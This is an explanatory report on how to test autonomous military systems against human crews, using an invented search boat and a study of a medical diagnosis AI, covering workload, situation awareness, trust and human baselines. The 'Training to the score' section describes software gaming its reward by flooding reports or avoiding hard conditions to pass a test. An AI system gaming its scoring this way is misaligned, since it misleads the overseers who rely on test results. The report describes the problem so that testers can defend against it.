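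The nearest substitute for questioning a machine is to record its internal workings, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. Testers log the sensor data, how the system represented its surroundings, and how it reached a decision. The logs may let them trace a missed barrel to a coding error, an inadequate algorithm, too little training data or a dirty lens. The method is still emerging, and the guidebook warns that the volume of data may overwhelm testers and that the logs may still not make an AI component understandable.

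Notes taken by human observers cannot replace recordings made by the system itself. An observer might write "overcast, choppy" for a whole afternoon in which the boat's camera took thousands of different pictures. Porter and colleagues explain that situations which look the same to a person may be different inputs for the system, so its behaviour would look partly random if judged from such notes. They want every system to record at least its own inputs and outputs, and preferably the steps between.

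Testers also cannot solve this problem by scoring each component separately and adding up the results. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that an integrated system can fail even when all its components work, and that tests with ideal inputs overestimate what it can do. The search boat's classifier may recognise 93 percent of barrels in sharp photographs but far fewer through spray. It may also recognise a barrel correctly, but only after the route planner has turned the boat away.

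### Yards gained

Intermediate outcome measures fall between the final score and the internal log, and score progress during the mission. Porter and colleagues explain them with American football, in which a team that advances the ball ten yards within four attempts gets four more. A coach who knows only that the team lost can hardly judge one choice of play in the second quarter. Yards gained and points scored are much closer to that choice, so they better indicate whether it was good.

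The analogy also shows how results can mislead about blame. A team may waste its first two downs on passes that were unlikely to work, reach third down with a long way to go, and fail. The third-down play is most directly connected with the failure, but the earlier choices may be the only reason the team was in trouble. Early decisions can matter most and still be the hardest to connect with the final result, because many other decisions come in between. The more decisions there are in between, the more missions testers need to detect a relationship. Continuous measures, such as yards, help because they carry more information than a win or a loss.

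For the search boat, the testers could count how many of the 20 contacts came within sensor range, how many of those the boat flagged, and how many it then reported in the right place. These counts would distinguish the two boats that each reported 16 contacts, because one would have had all 20 within range and the other only 17. The testers could make the same counts for crews, as long as they worked out a sensor range for lookouts with binoculars as well as for cameras.

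Intermediate measures transfer less reliably than final ones because they assume a particular way of doing the mission. Yards gained, for example, is a poor measure of a football team that is ahead with two minutes left, because the team may choose plays that gain few yards but use up time. Similarly, if the navy scored each boat on the share of the square it covered, it would penalise a boat that went straight to the lines of foam where floating objects collect, even if that boat found more of them. The number of contacts that came within range is a safer measure because it measures a result rather than a method.

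In 2020, Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Pentagon to develop intermediate measures. They expected programmes working alone to produce measures that were poor or that nobody else could use. They advised developing a standard process for creating measures before choosing particular ones, and involving statisticians, engineers, psychologists and military experts. They would add lawyers and philosophers for outcomes such as friendly fire.

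### Training to the score

Intermediate measures can also help train the system. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned to assign a value to positions in the middle of a game, so it could evaluate its play before the game ended. A developer could likewise reward the search boat's software for every contact it reports. But the software would then learn to earn the reward, which may not be the same as doing the mission.

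The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Porter and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They add that winners of AI competitions have often struggled when they moved to other tasks or metrics.

Signal detection theory shows how this could happen to the search boat. Suppose the developers reward correct reports but forget to penalise false ones. The easiest way to improve the score is then to lower the threshold. At a threshold of −1, with d′ still at 2, the boat would report 99.9 percent of the contacts and 84 percent of the empty cells. In a typical search, that means 20 contacts and about 67 false alarms. The boat's reports would be nearly useless, but it would easily pass a test that requires it to find 16 contacts.

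Penalising false alarms would stop this but might create another loophole. If the penalty is larger than the loss from a miss, the boat might learn to report nothing from rough water, where barrels and waves look alike. If the score also rewards speed, the boat might avoid rough water altogether. The robot arm in the Department of Defense guidebook would have a similar loophole if it had to avoid only the objects on a list, because no list can include everything that may enter the workspace.

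A crew could also exploit a badly written score, but a watchkeeper who reported 87 of the 100 cells would know that the captain didn't want this. Porter and colleagues observe that when people imagine an AI system making terrible decisions, they often describe programmers who failed to specify the common-sense goals that people take for granted. The pass mark of 16 was a fair indicator for crews partly because they had learned to search, and the navy counted contacts to check that they had. It is a weaker indicator for software that developers adjusted until the count was high enough.

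The roadmap offers several defences. Measures should be redundant, so a system has to do well on several scores for each part of the task. They should be blind, meaning developers know the mission and the general criteria but not the exact figures that will decide the result. Testers should vary the place and conditions, keep developers from collecting training data at the test sites, and perhaps randomly select the measures each time. Contracts should require an overall judgment of how well the system performed the mission.

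Blind measures are the hardest of these to reconcile with how the Pentagon buys equipment, because a contractor will reasonably ask what figures its model has to reach. The Department of Defense manual requires secret test data, which protect against a system that has memorised the examples but not against one that has learned to exploit the scoring rule. A boat that reports nearly every cell, for example, will score as well in a new bay as in a familiar one. The danger is most obvious with reinforcement learning, which the manual excludes.

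A contract for the search boat could state the pass mark for contacts and say that false alarms, position errors and time will also count, without giving their limits. The testers would choose a stretch of coast where the developers had never worked. An experienced officer would follow the whole search and write a separate assessment. The officer could object if the boat sailed past a swimmer, even if nobody had thought to measure that.

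## What happens to workload, usability and situation awareness measures?

Operator-state measures are much harder to transfer to autonomous systems than outcome measures are. When a boat no longer has a watchkeeper aboard, there is no fatigue aboard to measure, "workload" means something different, and situation awareness questions go to a supervisor ashore, who has a very different job.

### How testers score a person

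The standard workload questionnaire is the Task Load Index, which NASA developed over three years and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. After a task, the person rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance (a high number means they think they did badly). They then compare the factors two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one in each pair that added more to the workload. The number of times they choose a factor is its weight. Here are some invented answers from the radar watchkeeper in the sixth hour:

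| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

Dividing 990 by 15 gives a workload of 66. The simple average of the six ratings is only 53, partly because the watchkeeper sits all day and the low physical demand brings it down. Some researchers use the simple average anyway because it lets them skip the 15 pairs.

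A workload score is meant to warn that performance may soon suffer, because people with too much to do start to drop tasks. Testers can check whether it does by comparing the scores with measured performance. An example in DOT&E's *Survey Design Guidance* compares radar operators' workload ratings with the time they take to detect the first target, on crowded and sparse battlefields. But Wojton, Bieber and Porter write in *A multi-method approach to evaluating human-system interactions during operational testing* that testers often rely on questionnaires alone, and rarely study how people work with a system as rigorously as they study its physical performance.

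The System Usability Scale is shorter. The user rates ten statements about a product, alternately positive and negative, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each positive statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each negative one contributes 5 minus its rating. The tester multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the watchkeeper rates a new radar display, giving the positive statements three 4s and two 3s (13 points) and the negative ones three 2s and two 3s (another 13). The score is 26 × 2.5 = 65, slightly below the typical product's 68.

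The scale measures how usable people think a product is, so it is a better guide to whether they will accept the product than to how many contacts they will find with it. It was also written for products in general, and one statement, about wanting to use the system frequently, makes little sense for a distress beacon. Testers can leave out one unsuitable statement and multiply the total by 100/36 instead of 2.5, which changes the average score by less than a point. NASA went further and modified the scale. According to *Development and Validation of the NASA Modified System Usability Scale (NMSUS)*, astronauts in several spacecraft tests had commented on whether its statements seemed to measure usability.

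For situation awareness, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, recommend a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels:

- Perception is noticing what is there. The watchkeeper sees an echo two miles ahead.
- Comprehension is understanding what it means for the task. The echo is a fishing boat with its nets out, so the patrol boat can't pass close behind it.
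- Projection is anticipating what will happen next. The fishing boat will cross the bow in about six minutes.

The best-known measure of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The tester stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels, such as where the nearest vessel is and which vessel will come closest in the next ten minutes. The score is the percentage of correct answers. In a rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the simulation keeps running. The operator sees that a question is waiting, accepts it in a quiet moment, and gets a better score for a faster correct answer. Green and colleagues report that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well.

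Asking people how aware they feel is much easier but works less well. The most popular questionnaire predicts mission performance only weakly, and critics say it mostly measures workload. Another, developed for infantry, doesn't predict mission performance at all. People usually don't know when they have missed something, so their confidence is poor evidence of awareness. Good performance doesn't prove awareness either, because awareness only makes a good decision more likely.

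Real missions don't stop for questions, so Green and colleagues suggest asking them in a simulator, or in a separate exercise of less than a day within the operational test. Testers also need to interview experts beforehand to find out what a person in that job has to know, because a watchkeeper who cannot name the colour of a passing yacht may still be aware of everything that matters.

### When nobody is aboard

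Fatigue is the clearest case of a measure that no longer applies, because an uncrewed boat has no crew on board to get tired. A rule that nobody stands watch for more than four hours has no equivalent there either. Navies that want to measure fatigue in human lookouts have to do so separately from the Task Load Index, because NASA dropped the fatigue scale from an earlier nine-scale version as irrelevant to workload.

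The navy's reason for worrying about fatigue still applies, since the boat may search worse in the seventh hour than in the first. Salt may have dried on the camera lens, or the sun may be low and straight ahead. Testers can compare hit rates hour by hour for crews and for the boat. If both decline, the scores will look alike even though the remedies differ, such as sleep for the crew and a lens wiper for the boat.

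Frustration and effort cannot transfer either. Someone could perhaps define "mental demand" for a computer as the share of its processor in use, but a processor may run at 90 percent for months without trouble, whereas a watchkeeper who rates mental demand at 90 probably can't keep working for more than a few hours.

The term "workload" is still used in testing autonomous systems, but its meaning changes. A high score on the Task Load Index is undesirable because it means a person is under strain. The Department of Defense manual on autonomous systems defines workload as "how much work the system can handle", which makes a high score desirable. A test report that lists "workload: high" could therefore mean that the watchkeeper is severely overloaded or that the boat can track 40 vessels at once. Confusion is more likely because the manual's definition appears in a list about how people and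 machines work together, between response time and whether users can predict what the system will do. The department's general manual on test planning still uses the word in its human sense, so the same report could easily contain both meanings.

Testers can also measure this kind of capacity in people. They could add contacts to a simulated search until the watchkeeper misses more than one in ten, then do the same with the boat's software. The watchkeeper might reach that point at 12 contacts and the software at 40. Comparing those numbers is fair because capacity measured this way is an outcome measure.

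However, the test should continue past that point. An overloaded watchkeeper will probably stop logging buoys and keep watching the ferry. Software may drop whichever contact arrived last, or process all of them too slowly, unless its designers gave it priorities. An overloaded boat could therefore be more dangerous than an overloaded watchkeeper, even with more than three times the capacity.

Usability keeps its meaning, but testers should now examine the task of giving the boat its orders. For systems that people start and then leave alone, Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how useful and easy the operator finds the process of giving orders, how often the system starts a different task from the one intended, and whether the operator can tell which task it is doing. An officer might rate the order screen at 85 on the usability scale and still send the boat to the wrong square one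 time in 20, because the screen accepts a mistyped longitude without a warning. Counting the wrong squares would reveal this problem even if the questionnaire didn't.

An order can also differ from what the officer meant by it. In an example from Porter and colleagues, an operator chooses a destination expecting the vehicle to take a certain route, but it takes another. A helmsman would usually know which route the officer had in mind, or ask.

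### Can a machine have situation awareness?

If an autonomous boat is designed to keep an internal record of its surroundings, testers can check that record with a method much like freeze-and-question. They choose a random moment and compare what the boat had recorded with ground truth from the trackers on the contacts.

Suppose that at 2:10 p.m. there are nine barrels and a ferry within sensor range, and the boat has recorded all the barrels in the right places but missed the ferry. If every object counts equally, its perception score is 90 percent. Porter and colleagues, who discuss how to compare two teammates' pictures of a situation, advise weighting each piece of information by its importance to the decision. The same advice makes sense here. If the navy considers the ferry 11 times as important as a barrel, the boat's score is 9 out of 20, or 45 percent.

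Projection is just as easy to score. If the boat's record includes a prediction of where each object will be ten minutes later, at 2:20, the testers can compare it with where the objects are at that time.

In some ways the method works better for a machine than for a person. Testers don't have to interrupt the mission, and they can take a reading every second instead of a few times a day. Porter and colleagues point out that people cannot report everything that influences their decisions and sometimes give reasons that were not the real ones, a problem testers avoid with a machine.

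Comprehension is much harder to measure, because it means understanding what the facts imply for the task. The boat may have recorded "vessel, 14 knots, heading east" without representing that the vessel is a ferry full of passengers on a timetable. The tester could watch whether the boat gives the ferry extra room, but that would measure the boat's behaviour. Researchers measure people's awareness separately because behaviour can be a poor guide to it.

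Several other things are lost in moving from the watchkeeper to the boat:

- The questions are only a sample of what a person knows. A watchkeeper who answers nine of them correctly has probably noticed a good deal else, including things the tester never thought of. The boat's record contains only what its designers made room for. It can be perfect for barrels and ferries and have no place for a swimmer.
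- The evidence that the scores predict performance comes from people. For a boat, testers would have to establish the connection themselves, and perhaps again after each major software update.
- A person who notices a ferry ahead will normally take it into account. In software, the classifier may record the ferry correctly while the route planner, through a coding error, never receives the information.
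- Experts drew up the list of things to ask about by considering what a person needs to know. The boat may need other information, such as whether glare has blinded one of its cameras.

Some systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. They produce no readable record of their surroundings for testers to compare with ground truth, although testers can still study their behaviour.

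"Situation awareness" is a reasonable analogy for an autonomous system's perception and projection, but a weak one for its comprehension. A plainer name, such as "picture accuracy", would discourage people from assuming that the system comprehends its situation. A human pass mark of, say, 80 percent correct answers should not be applied to an autonomous boat, because that score is evidence of general understanding in a person but does not imply it in a boat.

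Green and colleagues also propose an alternative that would suit a boat better, though nobody has validated it. Before a mission, commanders list the information they most need. Testers could measure what percentage of the known items a unit reports, how many of the reports are correct and how long the reports take. These scores would work for a crew or an autonomous boat, but only because they measure reports without assessing the internal state of either.

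### Too much work and too little

If the boat has a supervisor, testers can use the original questionnaires and methods with that person almost unchanged. But the job is now to watch a machine that usually performs well, so the old pass marks may be wrong.

According to Porter and colleagues, performance stays roughly level across a range of workloads but drops steeply when workload is too low or too high. An overloaded supervisor skips some of the monitoring or takes too long to get round to everything. Someone who watches 12 boats and spends 20 seconds on each checks each boat once every four minutes. In that time, a boat moving at 10 knots travels about 1.2 kilometres, far enough to reach a ferry that was not there at the last check. Porter and colleagues would not call this meaningful human control, even though a human is technically in charge. They add that operational tests often include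 only fairly quiet scenarios, which would not reveal the problem.

Autonomy may also fail to reduce workload, because managing the machine can take as much attention as doing the task did. To find out, testers have to measure workload with and without the system. The system can still be useful if the scores are equal. On a normal day, the supervisors of an autonomous search boat may use all the attention it saves them to check on it. In an emergency, they can stop checking and the boat will go on searching, whereas with an ordinary boat the search would stop.

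At the low end of the plateau, people become bored and complacent, and are not ready when they have to step in. An upper limit on workload doesn't protect against this. If the navy's limit for watchkeepers is 70 on the Task Load Index, a supervisor who scores 15 passes but may be drowsy. Adding a lower limit would help only a little, because some supervisors will rate staying awake as hard work and score above it.

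Complacency takes time to develop, so a short test with new operators is unlikely to reveal it. Porter and colleagues recommend that units use the system for a long period before the formal test, and that the test itself be long too. If an autonomous boat needs help at random about once every 50 hours, an eight-hour test has only a 15 percent chance of including at least one such event. A month of eight-hour days would include about five. Testers could stage failures to save time, but a supervisor who deals with six in one day will expect more, and will be far more alert than one who has seen none for a month.

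They also advise extreme scepticism when a programme discovers a fault late and offers human oversight as the remedy. Suppose tests show the search boat doesn't recognise swimmers, and the programme office promises that the supervisor will watch for them. The supervisor would have to spot a head in the water on one of several screens, perhaps once a year and within a minute or so. The office should have to demonstrate that people can do this before anyone counts the supervisor as a safeguard.

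Situation awareness suffers similarly. Green and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley in which operators' comprehension of the situation was worse under full automation than under partial automation or none.

Much of the research on people who must take over from a machine is about cars. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, adapted the Task Load Index for cars that drive themselves but can ask the person to take back control. Their version has 19 questions in eight groups, including safety concerns and dealing with the car's interface. They tested it on 25 students, who each spent 15 minutes in a driving simulator. Each session had three periods of manual driving and three automated periods, during which the student worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. Students got 30 seconds' warning before they had to take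 over on a sunny highway, five seconds at night before a crowded tunnel, and a minute in heavy fog. Afterwards they filled in both the original questionnaire and the new one.

The overall scores had a correlation of 0.6, which Mosaferchi and colleagues consider acceptable. The two scores therefore share about 36 percent of their variation (0.6 × 0.6). The two scales for physical demand had a correlation of 0.58, and those for frustration 0.59. But the correlations for time pressure and the driver's own performance were practically zero. This is worrying because time pressure is central to a takeover, and the two questionnaires cannot both be measuring it properly. The estimates are rough because only 25 people took part. The students also rated the session only once, at the end, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the five-second takeover was harder than the one-minute takeover, or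 whether anyone took over well.

Other studies score the takeover itself. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) put drivers through nine simulated takeovers that combined three traffic densities with three side tasks. It measured their reaction times, their own ratings of how well they took over, and objective takeover quality, then examined how situation awareness and spare mental capacity affected each. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers heard a spoken request to take over because of either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, under three side-task conditions. One condition required them to remember a series of sounds and compare each with the one two places earlier. There is still no standard set of scores, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, proposes a classification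 of takeover outcomes that could help researchers agree on one.

A navy could copy these designs by having supervisors handle routine messages while a simulated boat heads for a net or a swimmer, then measuring how soon they notice and whether they choose the right response. If it also collected workload and situation awareness scores in the same trials, it could learn whether either one predicts a good takeover. Without that check, a score showing a comfortable workload is weak evidence that the supervisor will take over well.

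### Trust and reliance

Trust matters more for a supervisor than for a watchkeeper, because the supervisor must constantly decide whether to check the boat's work. Porter and colleagues define trust as a person's belief that they can depend on something when they are vulnerable. Trust should match what the system can do. A supervisor who trusts the boat too much will miss its errors, and one who trusts it too little will redo its work or leave it in the harbour.

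The match can vary from one task or condition to another, so testers should measure it separately for each. An invented example shows why:

| Condition | Boat's reports that were right | Average trust, out of 7 | Reports accepted without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, calm | 92% | 6.0 | 90% |
| Daylight, rough | 55% | 5.6 | 84% |
| Night, calm | 91% | 2.8 | 22% |

Supervisors trust the boat far too much in rough water, where nearly half its reports are wrong, and far too little on calm nights, when it does almost as well as by day. Averaging trust across all three conditions hides both problems, because the result, 4.8, looks healthy. The remedy is probably training the supervisors, since the boat's performance at night needs no improvement.

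The last column measures reliance, which is what people actually do. Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that for a long time researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. The Institute for Defense Analyses then developed a questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test. Ratings and behaviour can agree well. In an experiment by a team that included Hartzler, a scientist at the training company CAE USA, people rated their trust in a system's recommendations as they worked. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved as if they trusted the system. The team distinguished between following a recommendation, verifying it and rejecting it. These categories would also be useful for the boat's reports.

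A questionnaire may also measure something other than trust, which is a risk for any programme that writes its own shortly before a test. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the U.S. Army's attempt to write a trust questionnaire for armed drones and four-legged robots, with data from 114 soldiers at six events. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people answer in similar ways, and found four groups. Three made sense: whether the device followed the mission plan and worked, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that related to the rest in the wrong direction. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

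An earlier Army experiment shows why testers need to record performance, trust and reliance together. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on soldiers in Colorado who controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside another vehicle. Four crews fired live ammunition in seven scored engagements, each worth up to 100 points with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored 600, 684 and 685 out of 700. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299.

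The robotic vehicles scored well with three of the crews, but the soldiers who operated them rated their trustworthiness at an average of 1.57 and their autonomous capability at 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 7. The soldiers did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automated systems. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the technology was too new, and mention technical problems and a speed limit in autonomous mode. The high scores are therefore evidence of good gunnery, but they provide little evidence about the autonomy, because the crews had partly avoided using it. The gunners also rated the vehicles' autonomous driving poorly, although they had never used it. They may have got that opinion from the operators sitting next to them, so a trust rating doesn't always reflect the person's own experience.

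The soldiers in Colorado could work around the automation. In most operational tests, participants have to use the system, at least implicitly, because otherwise the testers would not get their planned data. Porter and colleagues point out that such tests cannot show whether people would choose to use the system, and they recommend mixing structured trials with freer ones in which use is optional. In some trials, for example, the navy could tell an officer to find a missing raft and provide both an autonomous boat and a crewed one. It would be useful to know if the officer keeps the autonomous boat in harbour whenever it is windy. But the navy also needs trials in which the boat must go out in the wind, to find out whether the officer was right to keep it in.

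Porter and colleagues say that military units leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment they are instructed to use. This is their reply to people who argue that trust is irrelevant in the armed forces because soldiers and sailors use what they are told to use.

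## How can a human baseline be measured fairly?

To show that its autonomous search boat is as good as a crew, the navy has to send crews out and count what they find. Its conclusion can change depending on which crews it sends, what it lets them use and how big a difference between boat and crew it will accept, even if the boat performs identically every time.

### Which people?

Suppose the navy measures four kinds of crew in daylight, in a square with 20 contacts. These are the invented results:

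| Crew | Average contacts found |
|---|---|
| Best in the fleet | 18.5 |
| Average, rested | 17.0 |
| Newly qualified | 15.5 |
| Average, after a night without sleep | 14.5 |

An autonomous boat that finds 16.5 contacts on average does better than the newly qualified crew and the tired crew, but worse than the other two. It is usually most useful to compare the machine with whoever would do the job without it. If the boat would take over searches that crews now do at the end of a long patrol, the navy should compare it with the tired crew, and the boat finds two more contacts per search than they do. But the navy should also ask whether adding a second crew, so that the two could work in shifts, would cost less than the boat. If so, the alternative to the boat is a rested crew, which finds half a contact more per search than the boat does.

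A newly qualified crew represents the lowest performance the navy already accepts. The navy accepts it partly because new crews improve, whereas the boat's software may not improve until somebody updates it. The best crew shows what is possible, which could help the navy decide whether to pay for more development. Rejecting the boat because it loses to that crew would make little sense if the fleet has only one crew that good.

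Averages can mislead too. If eight of the navy's ten crews find 18 contacts each and the other two find 13 each, the average is 17. An autonomous boat that finds 17 matches the average but does worse than eight of the ten crews. The navy would do better to replace only the two weak crews.

### One doctor or a hospital?

A recent medical study shows how much a test's result depends on whom the system is compared with. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of complex cases, while general physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet correctly diagnosed 36 percent.

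*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. It uses 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published as teaching puzzles. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another tries to avoid expensive tests.

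The doctors in the 2025 version were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines or any other outside source, and they averaged 19.9 percent, with a top score of 41 percent. The *Science* study also had doctors work without references, and they got 22 percent, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). If the doctors with and without references were otherwise similar, textbooks and a search engine raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. The same machine was 3.8 times as accurate as the doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as those with them.

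Both comparisons leave out the people who normally solve such cases. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, points out that difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams of doctors, and that the study included neither. Nori and colleagues explain that, for a possible cancer, a primary care physician forms initial hypotheses and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. But the doctors in the study could only ask questions, order tests or name a disease, so a generalist would have got no credit for knowing which specialist to call.

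Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with single physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on where the system will be used. In a remote clinic with one generalist and an internet connection, 83 percent against 36 percent is close to the right comparison, at least for hard cases. In a large hospital the alternative is a team, and this study doesn't show how a team would have scored. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". Microsoft defines this as outperforming the strongest human-run health systems, which is a much higher standard than outperforming a generalist working alone.

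The choice of cases also matters. None of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy or to have a minor condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure the system's false-alarm rate. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, 박 reports 80 percent for MAI-DxO and 47 percent for doctors. The system's lead is still large, but it shrank from 47 points to 33, mostly because the doctors did better.

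The machine's performance needs to be measured with the same care. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases with only a short prompt, according to Сизов, and Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors raised that by about four points. The panel made almost no difference on the emergency cases. Most of the lead over the doctors therefore came from the underlying model. The panel also cut the estimated cost of a hard case by about $3,000, from $8,400.

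Microsoft has planned a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would use a better human baseline. Patients will get their usual care, including specialist consultations, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors, who will be able to consult colleagues and records and see the patients in person.

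### The same conditions

The earlier version of the study tried to give doctors and AI systems equal conditions. Both got the same opening sentences and put their questions to the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests. Lower spending by the doctors doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though a doctor who orders fewer tests learns less. The doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO got 79.9 percent right for about $2,400.

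Identical conditions can still favour one side. The doctors worked through a text chat, which is how a language model always works but is a strange way to examine a patient. They were also told to complete as many cases as they could during the study period, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with a single baffling patient would probably think for longer, so the instructions may have hurried them even though there was no time limit.

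For the search boat, the sensors are the hardest condition to equalise. The navy could put a crew in a room ashore with the video from the boat's cameras, or send the crew to sea with binoculars. Suppose crews find 13 contacts on the video and 17 at sea, and the autonomous boat finds 15. The software then makes better use of the cameras than people do, but the boat as a whole does worse than a crew at sea. A developer deciding whether to improve the software or the cameras needs the comparison with the crew ashore, while a commander choosing which boat to send needs the comparison with the crew at sea.

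Information is easier to equalise, though testers may forget to do it. If the crew's briefing mentions that rafts have been drifting ashore near the headland, the software should get the same fact in a form it can use. If the software can't use such a fact, the crew should still get the full briefing, because real crews would, and because the boat's inability to use the information is a weakness the test should show.

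Whether both sides should get equal time depends on the task. An autonomous boat may be able to search for 20 hours without a break. When someone is in cold water, both sides should have the same few hours. But if the navy is clearing debris from a shipping lane with no deadline, it may be fairer to give both sides the same budget and let the boat use as many hours as the money buys.

### Practice and memory

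People usually get better at a test as they repeat it. A crew may lose two contacts on its first search because nobody has used the reporting tablet before, and on its second search it may remember where the barrels were. A few unscored practice runs would remove most of the tablet problem. To keep remembered barrel positions from helping, testers can prepare two layouts, A and B, and have half the crews start with each, so that any benefit from going second is spread evenly over both. This precaution, called counterbalancing, matters most when the same crews work under two conditions, such as video ashore and binoculars at sea. If every crew did the video search first, practice would make binoculars look better than they are.

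Nori and colleagues gave each doctor the cases in a different random order, so no case always came early, when the doctors were new to the chat, or late, when they were tired. The researchers also didn't tell the doctors which diagnoses were right, which limited how much they could learn during the study.

Software can also improve between searches. If the developers watch the first ten searches and adjust the classifier overnight, the boat's average over 20 searches combines results from two versions of the software. The navy should freeze the software for the whole comparison or treat each version as a separate machine.

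A language model may also have seen the answers in training, because the medical cases were online. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines for the same reason. To guard against memorization by the models, they held back the 56 most recent cases until they had settled their methods, and gave the doctors only those. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on them than on the full set, so memorization probably doesn't explain the 2025 results. This check is weaker for newer models. Microsoft has since tested its system with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and which could have trained on cases that were too recent for earlier models.

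The system and the doctors also need the same marker. In the medical study, this was OpenAI's o3, a language model that scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct. The best version of MAI-DxO in 2025 also used o3, so a reader might suspect favouritism. To check, physicians marked 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from the doctors. They disagreed with the automatic marker on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict in four of those five. Five disagreements are too few to explain the 60-point gap between the system and the doctors, though the physicians worked for Microsoft, which developed MAI-DxO.

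### How well do researchers report their baselines?

Most AI researchers report much less than this about the people they test. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people perform when they answer questions about pictures under controlled viewing conditions, includes an audit of 101 reports that introduced tests for AI models that handle both images and text. An AI model found the relevant passages in each report, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source. The results were poor:

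- 52 of the 101 reports had no human baseline at all.
- 49 had one, and 47 of those gave a numerical score.
- Only one of the 49 stated a time limit.
- Only one stated the resolution of the screen.

Some teams may have set a time limit without reporting it, so the audit is a better measure of reporting than of practice. Either way, anyone who wants to use the scores can't tell how long the human participants had. If lookouts identified 80 percent of the barrels in a set of photographs and a classifier identified 88 percent, the navy would need to know whether the lookouts had two seconds per picture or two minutes, and whether they used a laptop that shrank each picture to a quarter of its size while the classifier got every pixel.

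Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, a report that includes a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources the participants could use, and any differences between the people's test and the model's. If the researchers summarise the human scores with something other than the average or the measure they used for the model, such as the best person's score, they should briefly explain why.

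The standard doesn't require a human baseline, but researchers without one should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models. A navy testing a new control system for a supervisor of 30 boats, for example, could compare it with the previous system.

Little in the standard is specific to chemistry or biology, so a test report on the search boat could list the same details: the number of crews, their qualifications, how the navy chose them, what equipment they had and how their searches differed from the boat's. How the navy chose them may be the most revealing detail, because a commander who has to lend a crew for a month will probably not lend the best one.

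### Parity, superiority or a fixed level

Once the navy has a baseline, it has to decide how the boat must compare with it. It could require the boat to do about as well as the crews (parity) or better than them (superiority). Or it could set a fixed level of performance that the mission requires, regardless of how well the crews do.

Parity with human operators is a reasonable standard when the boat is cheaper or keeps people out of danger, since the navy gains something even if the search is no better. Requiring superiority makes more sense when the boat brings new risks. Porter and colleagues expect that the public, the law and troops will hold autonomous systems to higher standards than people and demand more evidence. A higher standard may be fair because copies of the same software can share a fault.

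A fixed performance level is the best standard when the mission provides one. If people in the water survive for about six hours and crews typically take seven to search the square, a boat that matches the crews will still arrive too late. Crews may also be far better than a routine job requires, in which case the navy could accept a boat that is clearly worse than they are.

Parity needs a margin because no test can show that two success rates are exactly equal. In what statisticians call a non-inferiority test, the navy decides beforehand how much worse than the crews the boat may be, say 10 percentage points, and the boat passes if the data rule out a larger gap. If crews fail on 10 percent of missions, a 10-point margin would allow a boat that fails almost twice as often.

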